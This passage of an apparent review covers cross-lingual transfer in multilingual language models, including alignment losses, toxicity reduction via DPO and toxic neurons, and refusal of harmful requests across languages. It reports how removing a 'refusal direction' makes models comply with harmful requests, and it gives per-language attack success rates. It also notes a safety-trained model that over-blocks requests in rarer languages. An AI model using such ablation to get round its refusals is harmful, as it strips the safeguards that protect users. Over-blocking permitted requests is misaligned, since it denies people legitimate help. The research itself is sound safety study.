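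Most of the slot-filling benefit went to the five languages in the alignment data. They gained 3.8 points in Llama and 4.9 in Qwen, while the other ten gained about 0.4 on average. This is consistent with alignment helping each language separately, but a little extra training on Welsh or Javanese sentences might have helped even without alignment. Training on the same sentences with an ordinary language-modelling loss would have tested this.

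The best layer for applying the alignment loss wasn't always the same for retrieval and transfer. Applying it to Llama's top layer mostly affected that layer alone, while applying it to a middle layer improved retrieval across much of the model. But slot filling scored slightly higher with the top layer (62.0) than with the middle layer (61.7), although the top layer's gains were less even across languages. Applying the loss to the eighth layer lowered the slot-filling score to 58.0, which was worse than with no alignment training.

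The method also lowered some scores. When the models had to extract names from longer texts and return them in a structured format, languages without task training gained 0.5 points, but the three languages that had it lost 1.0, mainly because Chinese fell by 2.2. Liu and Niehues suspect that pushing a whole text towards one average vector interferes with processing long inputs.

### Seven ways to align one encoder

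Veitsman and colleagues varied the type of alignment training more systematically. They further trained XLM-R Base on up to 100,000 translated sentence pairs in each of four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. They used three losses, alone and in every combination, which gave seven models per language pair and 28 in all.

The sentence loss works like Liu and Niehues's. The token loss pulls each token towards the stored vectors of all the tokens in the sentence and its translation, and away from random tokens. The masked-word loss trains the model to restore hidden words, as in XLM-R's original training.

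They then trained each model on two tasks in English, labelling parts of speech and identifying the topic of a sentence, and tested it in nine other languages. In one set of tests, fine-tuning could change the whole model. In the other, they froze the encoder and trained only a final classification layer, so the representations did not change after alignment training.

When the whole model could change, alignment training made almost no difference to accuracy, which stayed within 0.04 of the original model's 0.72 on parts of speech and 0.88 on topics. The effects were much larger with the encoder frozen. The next table shows the change in accuracy for the frozen models, as a range over the four language pairs. The retrieval column shows the change in the share of Kazakh–English translations that rank among the five nearest candidates, averaged over the models.

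| Loss used for alignment | Kazakh–English retrieval | Parts of speech | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words only | +0.04 | +0.06 to +0.10 | −0.04 to +0.02 |
| Tokens only | −0.67 | −0.09 to +0.01 | −0.20 to −0.06 |
| Sentences only | +0.06 | +0.01 to +0.04 | +0.10 to +0.15 |
| Sentences and masked words | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.07 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
| All three | +0.04 | −0.04 to −0.01 | +0.10 to +0.13 |

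Masked-word training and the full combination improved retrieval equally but helped different tasks. Masked-word training improved part-of-speech tagging and did little for topic classification, while the full combination improved topic classification and slightly harmed part-of-speech tagging. Neither result could have been predicted from the retrieval scores alone.

The token loss is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it might seem. Veitsman and colleagues present it as a case where training explicitly for alignment made performance worse, but it failed to align sentences and badly damaged the alignment XLM-R already had. Topic accuracy fell sharply along with retrieval, as one would expect if alignment helps.

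The gains on the topic task may not reflect better transfer either. A frozen XLM-R scores 0.72, and the best sentence-trained version scores about 0.87, roughly what the original model achieves after ordinary fine-tuning. The sentence loss trains XLM-R to summarise a sentence in one vector, which its original training never required, so it may simply have made the vectors more useful in every language, including English. English test scores for the same models would show whether the gap between languages narrowed, but the published results cover only the other nine languages.

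### Why an alignment loss can miss the task

Veitsman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, and it gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase a loss fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If $g_a$ is the gradient of the alignment loss and $g_t$ that of the task loss, then a small alignment step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss by about

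$$\Delta L_t\approx-\eta\, g_t\cdot g_a .$$

When the alignment and task gradients point in similar directions, improving alignment also improves task performance. When they point in opposite directions, improving alignment makes task performance worse. When they are at right angles, improving alignment doesn't change task performance, at least for a small step.

Two losses can be at right angles even though both depend on the same vectors. Suppose a sentence has two tokens and its vector is their average. The sentence loss then pushes both tokens in the same direction, say $u$. Now suppose the tagger has confused the noun with the verb. To correct this, training might need to push one token by $v$ and the other by $-v$. The product of the two gradients is

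$$u\cdot v+u\cdot(-v)=0 .$$

The average stays the same however far apart the token representations move, so the sentence loss doesn't affect whether the tagger labels the tokens correctly. A topic classifier that uses the average doesn't have this problem.

The measurements are partly consistent with this. For models trained with the sentence loss alone, the cosine between the alignment and task gradients was 0.12 to 0.18 for topics and −0.10 to −0.01 for parts of speech. Even 0.12 is a meaningful agreement, because two random directions in a space with 270 million dimensions (one dimension per XLM-R weight) would typically have a cosine of about 0.00006.

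Veitsman and colleagues conclude that this compatibility describes the effects of alignment better than closeness does, but their results only partly support that. With a frozen encoder, masked-word training brought the largest gains in part-of-speech tagging, even though the cosine between its gradient and the tagging gradient was only −0.02 to 0.08. Combining the sentence and masked-word losses raised topic accuracy by at least 0.11, although the cosine was between −0.03 and 0.03. A gradient describes one small step from one set of weights, whereas alignment training takes thousands of steps. The test may therefore explain why two objectives don't automatically help each other without predicting the final scores.

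### A board game in several languages

Real languages differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell whether shared representations would be enough for transfer. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) tested this with invented languages that record games of Othello, a board game on 64 squares. They wrote the same games in each language, using different tokens for the moves, and trained small language models to continue a game with a legal move in the same language.

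To measure alignment, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the positions of the pieces from the model's vectors for games in one language, then applied it to games in another. If the model represents the board the same way in both languages, the probe should still work. With two simple languages, the probe got 53 per cent of the squares right when the languages had no tokens in common, and 97 per cent when four moves had the same token in both.

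The model also used this shared representation. When the researchers edited the vectors to change a piece's position, the model's choice of legal moves changed accordingly. The edit worked almost as well with a probe trained on the other language.

In the transfer test, models were first trained on games that all began with the same three moves, which left them much to learn. Each model was then fine-tuned on games with varied openings, in one language only. Performance improved in that language but got worse in the other, even in models with eight shared tokens and well-aligned representations, so alignment alone was not enough for transfer.

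Transfer appeared when Hua and colleagues trained models to read games in either language but write every next move in a single common set of tokens. These models were also well aligned, and fine-tuning in one simple language improved performance in the other equally. The benefit was somewhat smaller with more complicated languages.

A likely explanation is that a model must both represent the board and use that representation to produce a move. When each language has its own tokens for moves, fine-tuning can improve the second step for one language but not the other. Classification tasks resemble the version with common outputs, since the label "positive" is the same whether the review is in English or Thai. Writing an answer in Thai resembles the version with separate outputs. Alignment may therefore help classification more than text generation, though a game with a few dozen tokens per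 language is very different from either.

Experiments on the transfer of facts suggest the same. Gaber and colleagues repeated their full word replacement, which gave both languages one vocabulary for input and output, with Russian instead of Arabic. The transfer of facts rose from 1.9 to 23.3 per cent, but only to 3.6 per cent when the translations were shuffled. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave it tokens in common with English, but those tokens did not share meanings, and no facts transferred.

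Transfer can also vary within a single model. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) trains small models on facts in synthetic languages. One model answered questions perfectly in the language it had learned the facts in. In the other language, it was perfect on years but not on cities. A single alignment score for the two languages could not capture that difference.

### When alignment is a useful predictor

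Alignment scores are most useful for comparing languages within one model. A developer who wants to know which of thirty languages will probably do worst after English fine-tuning can get a reasonable estimate by measuring alignment on a few hundred translated sentences. The estimate is useful even if training data, rather than alignment, determines how well each language does, because the developer only needs a prediction. The correlation between alignment and how well toxicity reduction transfers to other languages is also measured across languages within one model.

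Alignment is much less reliable for choosing between training methods. A method with 40 per cent retrieval may still transfer better than one with 70 per cent, as Qwen's results and the masked-word models suggest, so the developer has to test the task itself in the target language. Sentence retrieval is also more relevant to classifying topics than to labelling parts of speech, where the task concerns single words and a word-level measure like that of Gaschi and colleagues makes more sense.

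Nearly all of these interventions changed alignment without code-switching, mostly through losses that act directly on the vectors. Code-switched training changes the text the model learns to predict, so it may improve transfer for reasons unrelated to similarity, or improve similarity in ways that a contrastive loss doesn't. The best direct evidence is still the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain on Chinese XNLI after mixed pretraining, but that result doesn't separate the effect of alignment from other effects.

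Code-switching might do better in one respect than the shared tokens in the Othello experiment. A model that reads "Rondo is a" and must predict the Dutch "dorp" learns to produce one language from context in another, which brings it a little closer to having a common output. Hua and colleagues did not train a model on games that switch language partway through. Doing so would test this idea in a setting where representations and transfer are both easy to measure.

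## Reducing toxic output in seventeen languages with English training

The transfer experiments so far mostly test skills, such as labelling parts of speech or classifying topics. Developers also want safer behaviour to transfer, because most of the data for teaching it is in English. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models to avoid toxic text in English, and the models became much less toxic in other languages too. In the models they checked, toxicity fell more in languages that were better aligned with English. They used no code-switched training, so their results concern only the link from alignment to behaviour.

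### English pairs and prompts in 17 languages

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its original state.

The training data consisted of 24,576 English prompts from Wikipedia, each with two machine-generated continuations, one toxic and one non-toxic. The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a benchmark with about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to draw out insults, threats and obscenities. Each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt, and an automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored their toxicity from 0 to 1.

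The third column below gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5, averaged over 17 languages. The last column gives the perplexity of the continuations according to a separate multilingual model, where lower means more fluent.

| Model (parameters) | Weights trained | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion) | All | 46.8 → 3.9 | 18.7 → 23.7 |
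| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | All | 45.6 → 6.3 | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | Adapters | 49.2 → 14.5 | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Adapters | 55.5 → 21.4 | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Adapters | 64.2 → 20.1 | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | Adapters | 56.8 → 23.2 | 15.8 → 18.3 |

Toxicity fell by 92 per cent in mGPT but by only 59 to 71 per cent in the four larger models. Li and colleagues think the reductions were smaller because they trained the larger models through adapters, small sets of added weights that came to less than 2 per cent of the total. When they trained the smaller BLOOM model through adapters, it stayed more toxic than when they trained all its weights. This supports their explanation, though model size could also have contributed.

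All six models became somewhat less fluent. Part of this may be an artefact of the test, because about 40 per cent of the prompts already contain toxic words, which often makes a toxic continuation more predictable than a non-toxic one. The training seems to have had little effect on general ability, as the larger BLOOM model's scores on three benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese hardly changed.

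### Neurons that promote toxic words in many languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at mGPT's feed-forward layers, which update each token's vector separately. Such a layer consists of thousands of neurons. For a token with vector $x$, its output is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\sigma(k_j\cdot x).$$

The key vector $k_j$ determines which inputs activate neuron $j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that mostly lets positive values through. The value vector $v_j$ determines what the neuron adds to the token's vector, which makes some next words more likely and others less likely. A neuron can therefore be multilingual in two ways: prompts in several languages can activate it, and it can promote words in several languages.

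Li and colleagues trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction in the model's vectors that corresponds to toxicity. Of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, they took the 100 whose value vectors lay closest to this direction, and kept the 36 that were active on average while the model continued English prompts from RTP-LX. Some of these neurons clearly promote related words across languages. One raises the probability of words for sex and pornography in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. But they found no toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36, including one that mostly promotes single capital letters.

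They then changed the neurons' activations directly. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content turned harmless continuations of "I want to" into obscene ones in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. DPO had also lowered the average activation of the 36 neurons in every language, although all the training text was English.

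This fits the Othello experiment, in which alignment led to transfer only when the languages also shared an output. A neuron that promotes obscene words in four languages is a kind of shared output, so training that weakens it in English also weakens it in the other languages.

The 36 neurons can evidently control toxicity in many languages, but they may account for little of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four other models on the same 24,576 pairs and tested them in English. In each original model, they changed only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average values after DPO. This reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17 per cent in Mistral 7B and only about 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small changes across very many neurons, including many that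 push the output away from toxic words.

The two results are compatible because the interventions differ in strength. Yang and colleagues changed each activation by exactly as much as DPO had. Li and colleagues subtracted an amount they chose, and subtracting enough makes a neuron add the reverse of its usual vector, a stronger change than switching it off. Nobody has measured what share of DPO's effect the 36 neurons account for in mGPT, or whether the many small changes elsewhere are equally multilingual.

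Newer models also process toxic text in partly shared ways across languages. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors down into simpler features, to find the features that toxic text activates in 13 languages. In two Qwen3 models, these sets of features overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages, and much less between distant languages. Features found in English also detected toxic text in many other languages, particularly in the larger model. The paper did not test whether these features cause the models to produce toxic text.

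In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that respond to aggressive text in all seven of their languages, and dampen them whenever their activity gets too high while the model writes. They report better safety scores than earlier methods, with similar results in four other languages. Their method also shifts the model's vectors towards those of harmless text, and substitutes a fixed refusal if the neurons stay active, so the scores alone can't show how much the shared neurons contribute.

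### Retrieval accuracy as a predictor

If a toxic prompt in Korean has a vector similar to that of its English version, it should activate the same neurons, and weakening those neurons should reduce toxic output in Korean too. Li and colleagues therefore expected English training to work best in the languages most closely aligned with English.

They tested this with 200 toxic prompts that RTP-LX provides in every language. For each language, they measured how accurately the English versions of the prompts could be retrieved at each of mGPT's layers, and averaged the accuracy over the layers. To measure toxicity, they took the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations and averaged these scores over the prompts. The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. They report no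 correlation for Llama 3 or Aya 23.

The correlation of 0.73 is imprecise. Even if the 17 languages were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, and they are far from independent. Seven Romance and Germanic languages (Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish) form a cluster with the highest retrieval and the largest falls in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

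Two clusters like these can produce a strong correlation by themselves. Suppose the group of seven and the group of four differ by three standard deviations on both measures, while retrieval and toxicity reduction are completely unrelated within each group. The correlation over all eleven languages would still be

$$r=\frac{3^2\cdot\frac{7}{11}\cdot\frac{4}{11}}{1+3^2\cdot\frac{7}{11}\cdot\frac{4}{11}}\approx 0.68 .$$

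So the result may show little more than that English training works better in languages related to English. A stricter test would be whether retrieval predicts the differences among the seven European languages, which differ much less in script and ancestry.

The four languages at the bottom also have the least text in mGPT's training data, so the amount of training data could be the common cause here, as in the task experiments. The toxicity classifier may add to the pattern. If it is less accurate in languages with less data, it will miss some of the improvement there and make transfer look weaker than it is.

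Retrieval is also only a rough measure of what the mechanism requires. Whether a Korean prompt activates neuron $j$ depends on $k_j\cdot x$, the component of its vector in one direction, while retrieval depends on the whole vector. Prompts in a language could therefore score badly on retrieval and still activate the toxic neurons strongly, or score well and activate them weakly.

Most importantly, Li and colleagues did not change any model's alignment. They compared languages that were already more or less aligned with English, so they could not tell whether raising the alignment of Korean would make English training work better there. A direct test could use the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained with ordinary Chinese and the other with an equal amount of mixed-in Chinese. Giving both the same English preference training and then comparing their toxicity in Chinese would test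 whether code-switching helps the effect of that training carry over. The training takes little compute, as mGPT's took less than 12 hours.

### Later results with other models and methods

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) repeated the experiment with the same English pairs and newer models, most of them already trained to follow instructions. Toxicity again fell in other languages. The same average of highest scores fell from 0.55 to 0.32 in Aya 23, from 0.48 to 0.29 in Aya Expanse and from 0.55 to 0.37 in Llama 3.1, but only from 0.48 to 0.46 in Gemma 2.

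The English training reduced toxicity but also made Llama 3.1 continue in the wrong language more often. In one example, its answer to a German prompt was no longer toxic, but it wasn't in German. The two Aya models became less fluent, but they stayed in the right language as often as before, so switching to English can't explain their lower toxicity.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested what predicts the transfer. The table gives Spearman correlations with the fall in toxicity. The signs are reversed from the original, so a positive correlation means that higher values go with a larger fall. Web share is a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

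| Model | Similarity to English | Web share |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Aya Expanse | −0.47 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.08 | 0.44 |

They conclude that similarity to English predicts transfer only in the Gemma models, and that web share is the more consistent predictor. This is weaker evidence against the alignment explanation than it seems. They say their measure follows Li and colleagues, who used retrieval accuracy, but it is the average cosine similarity between each language's sentences and their English versions. That average is distorted when the vectors are crowded together, so they may have missed a link between similarity and transfer that retrieval accuracy would have shown. Most of the correlations are also weak for so few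 languages. With 16 languages besides English, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the 1 per cent level, and only the base Gemma model comes close on both measures.

The training method matters at least as much as the language. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the models on the preferred continuations alone, toxicity rose in all four instruction-tuned models. The rejected examples seem essential, which makes sense if the training works by making toxic words less likely.

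Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) also trained without rejected examples, and their findings in *Breaking mBad!* appear to contradict the transfer result. They fine-tuned Aya Expanse on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time. Training on English raised average toxicity across seven languages by about 2 points, from 23 on a scale of 100. But toxicity in English itself rose by 1.4 points, so there was no improvement to transfer. Training on Spanish or German lowered the average by 10.4 and 9.3 points respectively. Beniwal and colleagues attribute such differences to script and to each language's share of the pretraining data, but neither explains why English did worse than German, since English uses the Latin script and has plenty of data.

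### Continuing a toxic text and refusing a request

A model that writes less toxic continuations won't necessarily refuse harmful requests, because it can continue a text politely just by choosing different words. One RTP-LX prompt is a death threat against gay people. Before training, mGPT continued the Spanish version with more abuse. After training, it turned the threat into a quotation in a news story, in which an official confirms the deaths of "the young people". The new text includes no objection to the threat, but it counts as a success because it contains no insults.

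To refuse a harmful request, a model must detect the harm and decline to help. Many dangerous requests contain no offensive words, and polite, complete instructions for making a poison would probably get a low toxicity score. A model could still give those instructions after the neurons that promote obscenities and insults are weakened.

In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) treat safety failures and toxic output as two views of the same problem. This view is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into writing abuse, but it doesn't cover the polite instructions. Li and colleagues separate the two. They contrast their result with earlier studies in which English training against malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to a language as widely used as Chinese.

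## Refusal of harmful requests

Many models refuse harmful requests reliably in English but much less reliably in languages with little training data. If cross-lingual alignment transfers refusal from one language to another, bringing the representations of those languages closer to those of English should narrow the gap.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared how chat models represent harmful and harmless requests. At a chosen layer and token position, the refusal direction is the mean representation of the harmful requests minus that of the harmless ones:

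$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x).$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $N$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the model's vector for request $x$. A larger component of $h(x)$ along $r$ makes refusal more likely.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether this component affects behaviour. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and increasing it made them refuse harmless ones.

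Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are more similar to each other than to the directions for refusing tasks the model can't do. But pushing a model along any of these directions has much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

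### The same direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. They first measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. The table shows the compliance rates for six of the languages.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
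|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

They then calculated the refusal direction in one language and tested it in the others. Removing the English direction made the models far more compliant in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, usually bringing compliance close to 90 per cent or higher. Adding a direction reduced compliance. In Gemma, adding the English direction cut it to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

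These models evidently use much the same internal mechanism to refuse harmful requests in many languages. This mechanism resembles the common set of output tokens in the Othello experiment, which let an improvement in one language carry over to another. But a shared mechanism helps only if requests in each language can trigger it, and Llama still complied with 29 per cent of the harmful Korean requests.

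Wang and colleagues explain such failures by how poorly the models separate harmful from harmless requests outside English. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For one request, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other requests of its own kind and $b$ its mean distance to those of the other kind. Its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama, the average was 0.50 for English, 0.24 for Thai, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.22 for German. English also had the highest score in the other two models.

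Among languages other than English, silhouette scores explain little of the difference in refusal. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, higher than German, yet Llama complied with 83 per cent of the harmful Yoruba requests and under 4 per cent of the German ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even if the group lies close to the harmless requests. If so, the silhouette score is a poor predictor of refusal.

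The parallel directions show only that refusals look similar across languages when they occur. Before calculating a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded any harmful request that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, which probably excluded most of the Yoruba requests. A typical harmful request in Yoruba may not move the model in that direction at all.

### Languages where models rarely refuse

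Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the tests on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

| Language | Complied with harmful requests (%) | Complied with English direction added (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
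| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |

Separation follows compliance much more closely here than in Llama. The English direction also restored a good deal of refusal in Bashkir and Tajik, so the refusal mechanism exists in those languages even though harmful requests seldom trigger it.

The reverse test was less successful. The direction from Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, was similar to the English one and worked nearly as well in most languages. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (cosine −0.01) and had little effect on English refusals.

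Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5 to 33 per cent in English and from 25 to 72 per cent in Belarusian, so it must contain part of what the model uses to refuse in those languages. Ivanova may also have underestimated the directions' similarity to English by comparing them at layer 30. Bashkir resembled English most at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25.

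Some of the compliance could come from bad translations. Ivanova, who knows some Russian, Turkish and Farsi, used them to check the machine-translated requests and was least confident about Bashkir. But *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar disconnect. Within a language, direct translations of harmful requests and versions adapted to the local culture had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the representations shaped by English safety training.

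### Nearly identical vectors, different responses

High overall similarity doesn't guarantee the same response. Suppose a harmful request and its translation share a content component of 10. Their components along the refusal direction, which is at right angles to the content, are 2.0 and 0.6, and the model refuses when this component is at least 1.0. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is

$$\frac{10\cdot10+2.0\cdot0.6}{\sqrt{10^2+2.0^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+0.6^2}}\approx0.99 .$$

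A retrieval test would probably match the two requests, yet the model refuses only the first. If training raised the second request's refusal component from 0.6 to 1.0, the model would refuse both, but their cosine similarity would rise only from 0.991 to 0.995.

Pulling the two vectors together also doesn't determine whether the model refuses. It refuses both requests if both refusal components end up at the midpoint, 1.3, but neither request if both end up at 0.6, even though the vectors then match perfectly. The safety training has to keep the English component where it is while the other language's component moves towards it. This is an example of the compatibility between alignment and task gradients that Veitsman and colleagues studied.

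In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found something similar in real models. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, grouped by share of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in the ten most common languages and 43.9 per cent in the six rarest, which include Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. The drop was largest in Qwen, from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent, and smallest in Gemma, from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent.

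Aziz and colleagues calculated one direction from the ten common languages and scored requests in all 23 by their component along it. In most languages, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85 per cent chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. The models therefore represented the two kinds of request differently, but in the rarer languages the harmful ones scored lower overall and often fell below the range where refusal starts, like the 0.6 in the example.

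Increasing the component restored many refusals, but the rarer languages needed a larger increase. The model still answered some requests, so the shifted score is only part of the problem.

Because of this shift, it may help to set a separate threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues did this with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, then used a small classifier to determine whether to strengthen or weaken refusal for each request. In the six rarest languages, this widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points in the unmodified models to 54.5. With the same data, two earlier methods that also adjust the model's vectors produced gaps of 33.6 and 6.8 points, no better than the unmodified models.

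*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes the problem to poor separation instead. It reports that harmful requests lie closer to harmless ones in rarer languages than in English, and that the size of the difference correlates strongly with how often attacks succeed. Both accounts can be right. Suppose harmful requests score about 2.0 in English and 0.6 in Swahili, while harmless ones score about 0.2 in both. Harmful requests score higher than harmless ones in either language, but the margin is 1.8 in English and only 0.4 in Swahili. Either training the model to widen the Swahili margin or lowering the Swahili threshold would help.

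### Training that pulls translations together

The studies above compare languages within finished models. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead changed how similarly models represent different languages during safety training. They trained models on 2,835 English requests, each with a preferred safe response and a rejected unsafe one. They also translated the requests, but not the responses, into nine other languages, and added a loss that trains the model to represent all ten versions of a request alike.

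For each request, the method takes the vector of the last token in each of the $m$ versions, passes it through a linear layer and scales it to length 1. The vectors form the columns of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\geq\dots\geq\sigma_m$, which describe how much the vectors extend in each of $m$ independent directions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)},$$

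where $\tau$ is a constant. If all ten vectors are the same, $\sigma_1$ is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ and the rest are 0, so the loss is low. If all ten are at right angles to each other, every singular value is 1 and the loss is high.

The table shows the percentage of responses from Qwen 2.5 7B that GPT-4o judged safe on 180 new requests.

| Training | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Kurdish | Mean of ten languages |
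|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 96.1 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 59.6 |
| English preferences | 99.4 | 98.3 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 66.4 |
| English preferences and consistency loss | 99.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 95.9 |

English training alone hardly changed the Swahili responses, but adding the consistency loss made nearly all of them safe. In Gemma 2 9B, the loss raised the mean from 81.5 to 96.8 per cent. It also helped in five languages absent from the consistency training, including Thai and Javanese. In those languages, Qwen gave unsafe answers to 3.6 per cent of harmful requests (the attack success rate) after English training and 0.5 per cent with the loss.

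For comparison, Bu and colleagues used their data to reproduce the method from *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tries to make a model's preference for safe responses as strong in other languages as in English. The method raised Qwen's mean only to 65.5 per cent, although Bu and colleagues caution that it may do better with better data.

This is the most direct evidence that bringing representations closer together can spread safe behaviour, but a safe response is not always a refusal. In one published example, the trained model replies in English to a harmful Swahili question, asking the user to rephrase it in English or another language. GPT-4o can reasonably count that as safe, but the model hasn't detected the harm, and a harmless Swahili question might get the same reply. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model often answers in English when the question is in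 a rarer language, and that uncertainty about the language leads it to block requests.

The low Swahili score before training is also hard to interpret. Only 6.1 per cent of the original model's Swahili responses to the first set of requests were safe, but only 30.8 per cent were unsafe on a second set, whose scoring has a separate category for irrelevant or incoherent responses. Although the two sets contain different requests, the contrast suggests that many of the model's Swahili responses were nonsense rather than useful help with something harmful.

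It is also uncertain whether the loss aligned meanings. It rewards similar vectors for translations but, unlike the contrastive loss of Liu and Niehues, doesn't penalise similar vectors for unrelated requests. Bu and colleagues report that all ten languages became highly similar, based on the average similarity between translations of 20 requests. Without a baseline of mismatched requests, this could partly be because the vectors for all requests moved closer together, whatever their meaning.

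One of their own checks strengthens that doubt. When they corrupted 30 per cent of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting unrelated text, the mean safety rate stayed at 96.6 per cent. The method may be robust to errors, or it may teach the model to treat text in these languages as harmful without relying much on its meaning. Pairing each English request with translations of a different request, much like the random-word control of Rooryck and colleagues, would help distinguish these explanations.

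Bu and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. They did test general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 14 languages, but a model could keep its accuracy on these and still refuse harmless requests. Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.2 to 52.7 per cent, and Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. A stricter loss based on pairwise cosine similarity made Qwen slightly safer, at 98.1 per cent, but lowered its accuracy to 45.9.

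### Using the alignment a model already has

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the layer where translations of the same request cluster most strongly relative to texts in the same language. At that layer, they train a small classifier to judge whether a request is harmful, and then train the model to use the classifier's output when it responds. The safety training uses only English, Chinese and Korean.

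Swahili is therefore a real test of transfer. The original Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 56 per cent of harmful Swahili requests. After six standard kinds of training on the same three languages, the rate was between 44 and 57 per cent, but after LASA it was 13 per cent. In Bengali, LASA reduced the rate from 27 to 5 per cent, while the standard methods reduced it to between 11 and 19 per cent.

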